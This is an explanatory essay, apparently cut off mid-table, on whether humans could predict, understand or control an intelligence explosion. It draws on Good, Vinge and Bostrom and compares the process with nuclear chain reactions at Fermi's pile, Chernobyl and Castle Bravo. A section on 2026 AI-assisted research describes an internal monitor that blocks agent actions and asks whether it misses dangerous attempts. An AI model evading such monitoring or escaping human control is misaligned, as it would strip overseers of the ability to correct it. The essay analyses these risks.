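# Whether humans can understand or control what follows an intelligence explosion, and the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction

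## What an intelligence explosion is, and the three questions about what follows it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones. This feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, can run with or without humans involved. It amounts to an explosion only if it compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The expected product is a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

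No such explosion has happened, so every claim about its aftermath is an inference from argument, analogy or early trends. Some writers infer that humans could not predict what follows. Others hold that humans could not understand it, or could not control it. Many compare the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. These three claims need separate arguments, but the early texts on the subject tend to treat them as one.

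### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins by asserting that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

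The early steps of Good's argument are sound, or nearly so. If people managed to design the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But it doesn't follow that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Suppose the first machine's successor gains 100 points of ability on it, the next gains 50, the next 25, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good argued, but the total gain never reaches 200. Or suppose the gains stay large but each new design takes a decade of experiments and chip-building. Whether there is an explosion depends on both the size of each step and the time it takes, and Good's premises specify neither. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. It wasn't, but this counts against his sense of timing more than against the argument,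 which only concerns what happens once the machine exists.

Good said his claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the argument in his 1993 essay on the singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, ended the quotation just before it.

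The condition is strange because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which must already be docile enough to teach them. Some control, or some luck, therefore has to come first. People must also be able to understand the instructions, and before they switch the machine on, they would presumably want grounds for expecting it to be docile. The condition thus involves control, understanding and prediction, and the argument for an explosion doesn't establish any of them.

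Six years earlier, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) described the same "explosion" and said it could end in either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In that version people secure the outcome beforehand, through the machines' aims, whereas in the 1965 version they rely on the machine's cooperation once it exists. Proving that one of these kinds of control is impossible would not by itself show that the other is impossible.

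### Three claims under the word "singularity"

Much of the later debate uses the word "singularity" instead. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his 1958 memoir of his friend, in a single sentence about a conversation on accelerating technology. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. In the typescript that Ulam (1957) sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, this sentence directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. The passage does not mention thinking machines, and it is unclear whether Ulam meant that life after the singularity would be unknowable or only very different.

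The word later took on several meanings. Sandberg listed nine, from accelerating change to infinite progress within a finite time, though he thought few if any people found the latter plausible. He saw three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. According to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described three "schools" that nearly match these groups.

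Sandberg credited the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had made it in 1998 in a debate about Vinge's ideas. The economist Robin Hanson organised the debate, and his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen of the 34 people he invited commented and that Vinge then replied. Bostrom complained that "the singularity" bundled three distinct claims, and that nobody could tell whether a singularity had occurred if only two of them came true. He called them Verticality (technological change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (machines far smarter than people come to exist) and Unpredictability.

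The last is the unpredictability thesis, which holds that humans cannot know what follows superintelligence. This is a very strong claim, because it goes beyond saying that humans do not know.

The other two claims can be true while this one is false. A simple growth model that Sandberg discussed makes the point. Let X stand for the level of knowledge and K for the most that anyone could ever know, and let X grow at the rate

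dX/dt = gX(K − X),

where g is a constant. While X is small, growth is close to exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows, and X levels off just under K. Now read X as the ability of AI systems, put K far above the best humans and make g large. Change is then extremely fast, and superintelligence arrives. Yet anyone who knew g, K and the starting level could work out in advance when the steep stretch would come and where it would end. Real forecasters know none of these numbers for AI, so the model is no reason for confidence about the actual future. But their trouble would come from missing information, and neither the speed of the change nor the intelligence at the end of it makes such information unobtainable in principle.

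If a singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether one happens depends on the observer, as Bostrom (1997) pointed out in the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*. Someone who found a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence would not undergo a singularity, even amid immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power.

The claims also don't imply one another in the other direction. Superintelligence might arrive slowly, over decades, and forecasters fail to predict markets and weather even though no superintelligence is involved. In his response to Bostrom, Vinge called very fast change a plausible side effect of superintelligence and reduced his own position to two points, that superhuman intelligence might come fairly soon and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the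 past. The second point is about understanding, whereas the earlier talk of a horizon was about prediction. This shift is easy to miss, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

### Prediction, understanding and control

Predicting something means saying in advance what will happen, and doing so better than someone with no relevant information. Prediction comes in degrees. Bostrom (2009) argued in *The Future of Humanity* that ruling out even one scenario counts as prediction, as does having a good reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Forecasts also don't always get worse as they extend further into the future. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. By this standard, the unpredictability thesis at full strength is extremely demanding, because it requires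 that people could rule out nothing about the world after superintelligence, and that no way of assigning probabilities to its possible forms would be more reasonable than any other.

Understanding a process means knowing why it happens. A person who understands it can explain it and say, at least roughly, how it would have gone under other conditions. Understanding, too, has levels. An airline passenger may know that a jet engine works by throwing air backwards but be unable to follow the design of a turbine blade.

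Control is the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes. With AI systems, people use the word in four senses: containing a system so that it can affect the world only through certain channels, correcting it when it goes wrong, setting its aims beforehand, and limiting how fast it develops. Someone might have one of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a laboratory could slow down its research without knowing how to correct the systems it produces.

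Everyday cases show that people can understand, predict or control something without being able to do all three. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from records of past ones, without a physical account of the Earth's shadow. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, and doctors used it reliably against pain and fever for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. Until then, they could predict the drug's effects and use it to control symptoms without knowing how it worked. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given town in six weeks. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees without any prediction of when somebody will open a window.

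These cases lack a large gap in intelligence between the two parties. Finney (1998), another participant in the debate about Vinge, discussed a case that has one, humans and insects. He was responding to the common claim that a posthuman mind would be to humans as humans are to insects, and that analysis is therefore hopeless. Finney replied that insects do rather well on their own terms. A butterfly's instincts treat a human as a large animal and a possible threat, which is correct often enough to be useful. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for as long as there have been people, with no notion of what a person is. Finney concluded that, if the analogy is good, humans might predict some simple aspects of a superior mind's behavior without coming close to following its thoughts.

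That is a fair example of prediction without understanding, but it is little reason to expect control. The butterfly's rule works for a hand or a net, but it doesn't help the butterfly predict that a farmer is about to plough up the meadow. Even if the butterfly could predict this, it couldn't stop him.

The three abilities partly depend on one another. Bostrom observed that meaningful decisions always require some prediction, because anyone choosing an action must have a view of what it will lead to. Deliberate control therefore needs at least a few conditional forecasts, such as "if we do this, that will result". The thermostat needs only one, that heating warms the room. If the unpredictability thesis were true without exception, even these forecasts would be impossible, and so would deliberate control. Bostrom had concluded in 1998 that people who really believed the thesis would have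 no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome. They would also have no reason to warn of a bad one, since calling the aftermath probably catastrophic contradicts calling it completely unknowable.

People can lose control of a process and still be able to predict it. Passengers on a train with failed brakes, for example, may know where it is going.

### AI systems in AI research, late 2026

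Recursive self-improvement with humans in the loop is already happening. How far it has gone is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from the companies doing it. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of public statistics and gave its own values for them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that its main AI model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and other reporters highlighted this figure.

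The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in more detail in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group, and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Work counts as "led" when the AI completes most of it from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work, and had Claude investigate how staff and AI systems carried out each kind. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned the levels. None of the work reached full autonomy, and over 90 percent was at least collaborative. In February, Claude had led less than 1 percent of the work.

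There are two reasons for caution about that jump. Claude rated Claude's performance, and the report doesn't indicate how closely human raters would have agreed. The share of work above a threshold can also jump when the underlying change is gradual, if many tasks are just below the threshold and cross it at about the same time.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

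Other figures from Anthropic suggest how much the loop still depends on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the total working hours of Anthropic's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) passed those of its human staff in March 2026. But agents in sessions with an employee spent around 80 percent of the time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval.

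AI can perform much of a task without making AI improve much faster, and only faster improvement would make an explosion. In September Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a newer estimate on November 5 after examining Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

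The two findings are probably compatible, though they sound opposed. A rate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling. If the contributions simply add up and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. But the upper end of METR's interval is high enough for AI alone to have doubled the pace. METR also found that AI's contribution grew over the period, so an average since October 2025 may understate the latest rate.

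METR also collected self-reports from informal polls, in which employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The wide gap between twelve and 1.9 suggests that either people overrate the help they get or individual output is a poor guide to the speed of the whole enterprise. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

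According to METR, human researchers remain in charge of the process, and AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Researchers including Chan, Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki had already written a paper about the prospect of such acceleration in September.

The September statistics cover oversight as well as speed. IT之家 reported that in August an automatic monitor at Anthropic checked over a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and marks some 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human. It is unclear from the block rate alone whether the agents seldom try anything dangerous or the monitor seldom recognises it when they do.

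## How a nuclear chain reaction is predicted and controlled

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) traced the comparison between self-improving AI and nuclear weapons to one property of a nuclear pile, the stack of material in which a chain reaction runs. A pile does very little until it reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction grows faster than the people who assembled it can respond. The physics is simple enough that physicists could calculate where this change would occur before anyone had observed it.

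### The multiplication factor and the generation time

In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two lighter ones. According to the textbook *Fundamentals of Nuclear Reactor Physics* (2008), each split releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, roughly 50 million times as much as a carbon atom releases when it burns. Each split also releases new neutrons, 2.43 on average according to a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of these neutrons escape the material, some are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them, and the rest cause new fissions.

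The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and every chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, the material is critical and the reaction stays level at whatever power it has. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. A power station's reactor is critical whenever it runs at constant power, although "going critical" suggests an accident in everyday speech. The value of k depends on size as well as material. A larger lump has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, which is why there is a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

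How fast the reaction grows also depends on the generation time, l, which is the time from one fission to the next. Each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k. When k is close to 1, a population that starts at n₀ has therefore grown after t seconds to very nearly

n(t) = n₀ exp[(k − 1)t / l].

The power rises by a factor e, about 2.72, every l/(k − 1) seconds. Engineers call this time the reactor period.

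Suppose k is 1.001, so that 1,000 fissions cause 1,001 more, and each generation takes 0.0001 seconds. The period is then 0.0001/0.001, or a tenth of a second. In one second the reaction goes through 10,000 generations and the power rises about 22,000-fold. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV* (2018), a set of BYU lecture slides, gives the same result. Nobody could control a reactor whose power rose this fast, even though its k is only a tenth of a percent above 1.

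Real reactors are much slower because some neutrons come late. Most are prompt, which means that they appear at the instant of fission. But a few of the fragments emit a neutron only when they decay, and the IAEA text gives half-lives for them from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. These delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 percent of the total for uranium-235, and their average delay is about 12.8 seconds. The average generation time is then

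0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8 ≈ 0.083 seconds,

which is more than 800 times the prompt value. With k still at 1.001, the period becomes 83 seconds, and in the first second the power rises by 1.2 percent.

This simple average somewhat overstates the period. In a growing reaction, the neutrons with the longest delays come from earlier, when there were fewer fissions, so they contribute less than the average assumes. The usual method divides the delayed neutrons into six groups with separate half-lives and gives a period of a little under a minute. That is still hundreds of times longer than a tenth of a second, and it gives people and motors time to move a control rod.

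### Prompt criticality

The delay helps only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. If k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the material is prompt critical. For uranium-235 this happens at a k of about 1.0065, so a reactor can safely raise its power only within a range of k less than one percent wide. For plutonium-239, the BYU slides give a delayed share of 0.2 percent, which makes the range about a third as wide. According to *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006), power reactors keep k below 1 for prompt neutrons alone and exceed 1 only with the delayed ones.

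Two examples from the IAEA's training material, both for a small research reactor, show how much depends on staying inside this range. With k at 1.0025, the power rises by 5 percent in one second. In the second example k is 1.012, which is past prompt critical, though its excess over 1 is not quite five times larger. With a generation time of 60 millionths of a second, the calculated power rises in one second by a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real reactor would never reach that power, because the growth law holds only while k stays constant, and the heat would change k or destroy the reactor long before then.

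According to *Stable Period Equation* (1993), a page of the US Department of Energy's handbook on reactor theory, the period shortens smoothly as k passes through prompt critical, and neutrons do not suddenly behave differently there. Prompt critical marks where the slow timescale gives way to the fast one. But a reactor that even approaches it is likely to suffer damage, since past it the power can rise by several thousand percent in under a second.

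### Chicago, 1942

In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built the first pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick and set lumps of uranium and uranium oxide among them. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. As the pile grew, fewer neutrons escaped and k rose. The group wanted to predict the layer at which k would reach 1.

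They could find out because a subcritical pile already responds to its own k. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. If S of them appear in each generation, and each starts a chain that shrinks by the factor k at every step, the total number of neutrons settles at

S + Sk + Sk² + … = S/(1 − k).

The count is ten times S at k = 0.9 and a hundred times S at k = 0.99. It grows without limit as k approaches 1, so its inverse falls towards zero. Anyone who plots the inverse while building the reactor can extend the line to zero and read off the critical point.

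Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, described how the group did this. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius R, in centimetres, by this activity A. The quotient would have stayed constant if an infinitely large pile of the same materials had a k of exactly 1. Instead it fell steadily. These are some of Fermi's values:

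| Layers built | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the first two rows reaches zero at layer 49. Lines through the next pairs of rows reach zero at layers 52, 54 and 56. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the group stopped building at layer 57. The early estimates were all too low, which was safe because it led the builders to be careful sooner than necessary. The activity at the pile's centre rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, before the pile became critical.

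The estimates made before construction were less accurate. The group had tested samples of the materials and planned a roughly spherical pile. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history (reproduced by Atomic Archive), reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the tests had understated k by about 0.003 or 0.004, which is about half the difference between critical and prompt critical. If the builders had finished the sphere as planned without measuring, they could have gone well past the point they were aiming for.

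The group also installed controls before the pile could sustain a chain reaction. Well below the layer at which the pile would become critical, they began inserting strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile. They removed the strips once a day, with precautions, to check their progress. Any one of the strips was enough to keep the finished pile subcritical. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile and released them if the neutron intensity rose above a set limit, and weights then pulled them in. Another rod, driven by two motors, could adjust the reaction automatically. On the day of the test, according to Argonne National Laboratory, Norman Hilberry also stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency rod. He later recalled that he "felt silly as hell" because they all knew the scientific work would be all right.

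On December 2, George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod on Fermi's instructions, according to the Nuclear Museum. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. If all the neutrons had been prompt and a generation had taken a thousandth of a second, the intensity would have risen by a factor of e every 1.7 seconds. Fermi credited the delayed neutrons with making the pile rather easy to run by hand. An operator pulled the rod out, let the intensity rise for a few minutes and pushed it back to about the critical position. After that, the operator only had to move the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to make up for changes in air pressure.

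The first run ended at about half a watt, when the automatic safety device pulled in the rods. Ten days later the group raised the power to 200 watts and stopped there because of the radiation outside the building. Fermi's group could predict and control this reaction, and they understood it well enough to explain why they could. But much of their success came from proceeding slowly enough to correct the theory with measurements.

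### Feedback, and how Chernobyl lost its margin

Operators set k, but in a working reactor it also responds to the power. If a rise in power lowers k, the feedback is negative and the reaction tends to stabilize by itself. Uranium fuel provides some negative feedback because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons without splitting when it is hot. Some research reactors are designed to survive prompt criticality, using fuel with very strong negative feedback. Their operators deliberately take them past prompt critical to produce short pulses, as the IAEA text mentions. The power rises sharply, the fuel heats up, and k drops below 1, which ends the pulse.

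If a rise in power raises k, the feedback is positive, and a small disturbance can grow. The Soviet RBMK reactors at Chernobyl had positive feedback from boiling. In most power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so when the water boils away, fewer neutrons are slowed and k falls. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. When more power turns more of the water to steam, fewer neutrons are absorbed, so k rises and power increases further.

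On the night of April 26, 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether its turbine could still drive some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Johnson (2019) noted in *Recap of Chernobyl accident causes* that a nine-hour delay at half power had changed the state of the reactor. One reason was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after the power falls. To compensate, the operators pulled out control rods, using up what was supposed to be a reserve.

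The plant had rules about this reserve. In an account published in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, gave the normal margin as the equivalent of 28 to 32 rods in the core. Below 26, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Later reconstructions of the accident put the margin at about eight. The authorities had added these limits after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and Dyatlov said that the staff at Chernobyl thought they concerned the distribution of power in the core. On that reading, a thin margin would make the reactor harder to run but would not suggest that the emergency shutdown might fail.

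The shutdown made things worse at first. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, and when a rod came down from its highest position, this graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived, so k rose there for the first few seconds. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later the alarms for a runaway rise in power were on. The operating log for 1:24 records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they were fully inserted. The training manual *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004) attributes the explosion of the core to the kind of rapid rise in power that prompt neutrons produce on their own.

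Specialists still disagree about whether the runaway started because the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core before anyone pressed the shutdown button, or because someone pressed the button. The IAEA's safety advisers held that the reduced flow was at least partly responsible, but Dyatlov objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow had fallen by only 10 percent in 36 seconds. The dispute affects how much blame the operators deserve, but either way a reactor with a different design would have been far less likely to explode.

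Official explanations of the Chernobyl accident gradually gave more weight to the reactor's design. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the Soviet authorities blamed a series of operator errors but also admitted that the boiling effect was decisive. The IAEA's revised report (1992) drew on new information about the reactor's design and about a failure to pass on operating experience. Johnson also listed among the causes that experience from other plants had not reached Chernobyl. The physics was well known by 1986, but the operators did not know how their reactor would respond to the shutdown button.

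### Predicting a reaction that nobody can stop

Bomb designers want the prompt growth that reactor operators avoid. Suppose k is 2 and a generation takes a hundred-millionth of a second, since a bomb uses fast neutrons. In less than a millionth of a second, about 80 doublings take the reaction from a single fission to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. No control rod could move fast enough to stop it. The reaction ends when the material flies apart and k falls below 1. People can control the reaction only beforehand, through the bomb's design and the decision to fire it.

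They therefore had to rely on calculation. Before the first test in 1945, some of them worried a great deal that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk it.

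Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this danger in a report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs, so it may not match the wartime reasoning in every detail. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to hot air with the rate at which fast electrons in that air radiate energy away. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the burning dies out, just as a chain reaction does when k is below 1.

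The three physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, and that each reaction would yield as much energy as the most energetic one they considered likely. Even then, more energy was lost than produced at every temperature. The ratio of losses to production shrank as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a fireball large enough to matter, the electrons would lose further energy to the light passing through it.

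"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) ends by acknowledging that its argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations, and it calls for more work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) might burn, but only if ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

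A forecast for a hydrogen bomb was much less accurate. The United States tested the device at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, in a test named Castle Bravo. Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006) gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but the device produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the fallout covered 7,000 square miles and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

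The usual explanation for the error is that the designers overlooked a reaction in their fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it readily turns into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the more common lithium-7 as useless, although fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to an underestimate of the lithium fuel. The explanation is plausible because the accepted figure for how readily lithium-7 makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

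The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong, however. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reported that, in modern Los Alamos calculations, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. Bates and Chadwick asked colleagues at Livermore to check this with separate computer codes, and the results were similar. The detailed calculations are in an internal laboratory report, so outsiders cannot easily examine them, but similar results from two weapons laboratories using their own codes are better evidence than a story handed down from the time. Bates and Chadwick could only speculate about the true cause, which may have been poor data on how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and they thought that nobody may ever fully understand it.

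Bravo's designers got its yield wrong by a factor of about 2.5, and seventy years later specialists still can't say why. According to the amateur history site Sonicbomb, one other device in the same series gave far less than its predicted yield, and two gave more than twice theirs. Such yields are "roughly predictable" only if the phrase allows for errors of this size and the occasional dud. Still, Bravo was the kind of event its designers expected, a thermonuclear explosion that ended by itself.

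An error by a factor of 2.5 would have been more than enough to invalidate the atmospheric calculation at its narrowest margin. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could choose every uncertain value to count against their conclusion. Bravo's designers had to predict a specific yield. They might have protected people by planning for a much larger one, but their stated upper limit was 8 megatons, about half the actual yield.

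## What the chain reaction analogy claims about self-improving AI

Turing (1950) made an early comparison between a thinking machine and a nuclear pile, but he was discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, not self-improvement. On that view, a machine responds for a while to an idea that a person gives it and then falls quiet, just as the disturbance from a stray neutron dies away in a pile below critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing, and Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" as well. Most human minds seemed to him to be subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea they were given. In a small proportion of minds, one idea might set off a whole theory.

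Turing did not treat his analogy as evidence about machines. He called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. His chain reaction also differs from the one Good described fifteen years later, in which machines produce a better designer at every step. In Turing's version, ideas lead to more ideas but the mind that has them stays the same, as when a mathematician produces theory after theory without becoming a better mathematician.

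### Yudkowsky's use of Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the nuclear pile in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. The physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it was critical, events inside it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions. He argued that the pace of AI research is likewise a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve itself.

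Fermi's group added material steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed completely when k passed 1. Yudkowsky expected a similar difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. If he was right, AI systems could change abruptly even though the people working on them were making steady progress. He also used the pile as a lesson from history in the blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

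By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the comparison into a question for economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment. In a summary titled *New report*, he asked what an investment in cognition yields, whether a system can reinvest the yield to make itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or blows up. As one piece of evidence, he cited the growth of the brain in human ancestors, which he took to show that extra brain size was bringing increasing returns in fitness, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. This is weak evidence about AI because the improvements came from natural selection. Our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design better ones, and the argument is about that kind of self-improvement.

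Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to reactors in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the tenth chapter, is mostly about understanding. The pile had no containment building, it stood under a stadium in a large city, and the people who stacked its bricks were school dropouts waiting for the draft. It did no harm because Fermi knew the rules that governed it. Before the last withdrawal of the control rod, he announced that the radioactivity would climb and would not level off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are very far from being able to model their systems even a fraction as well, so they may reach a comparable threshold without knowing where it is.

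The supplement also contains a dialogue about a world in which people stack the same bricks without an Enrico Fermi. One character thinks the bricks must be safe because every self-reinforcing process reaches a limit. The other replies that a supernova cannot get infinitely hot either. This is a good reply, since a limit can be far too high to protect anyone. The second character also argues that scientists' disagreement about where the threshold lies is a reason to stop. That argument depends on having good grounds to believe a threshold exists. Readers of the dialogue know that the bricks have one, but people disagree about whether AI does.

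If Anyone Builds It gives Fermi's theory a little too much credit. His group's tests had understated k, and they avoided overshooting by taking readings as the pile grew. The 0.65 percent margin between a working reactor and an exploding one is also less strict than the supplement suggests, because some research reactors exceed it on purpose and then shut themselves down. So a builder can safely approach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lies, given a reliable warning and a way to stop. Whether AI developers have such a warning depends on how closely the parts of AI self-improvement correspond to those of a nuclear chain reaction.

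### Matching the parts

| In a pile | In self-improving AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons | Improvements, or the research work that produces them | Improvements differ greatly in size and kind |
| Multiplication factor, k | Returns on research, meaning how much further improvement each improvement brings | Nobody has an agreed way to measure it |
| Generation time | Time needed to build a successor | Different loops run at very different speeds |
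| Delayed neutrons | Steps that wait for people, experiments or training runs | AI systems may shorten these steps or take them over |
| Layers of uranium and graphite | Computing power, data and researchers | The loop may itself add to them |

The last row marks a large difference. Neutrons multiply in a pile but don't rebuild it, so apart from effects such as heating, k stays where the builders set it, and the number of neutrons then grows exponentially at a fixed rate. In recursive self-improvement, each round produces a better improver, which can change the multiplication factor for the next round. The reactor at Chernobyl is a closer match than Fermi's pile, because a rise in its power could raise k.

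This difference means growth could be faster than in a simple chain reaction, where a constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth. But the feedback can also be negative. If AI systems make the easiest improvements first, each round leaves harder ones for the next, and the multiplication factor falls. The analogy doesn't show which effect is stronger, and most of the debate about intelligence explosions is over this question.

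### A soft threshold

Many models express the balance between the two effects with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency means the useful work produced by a given amount of computing. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

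Suppose software has just doubled in efficiency. The definition of r implies that the next doubling requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the amount of extra research needed is 2^(1/r) times what the last doubling took. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, the research needed grows 1.78-fold while the workforce grows twofold, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8 the research needed grows 2.38-fold, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. The threshold is at r = 1, where the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

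If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these times for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold:

| r | Each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
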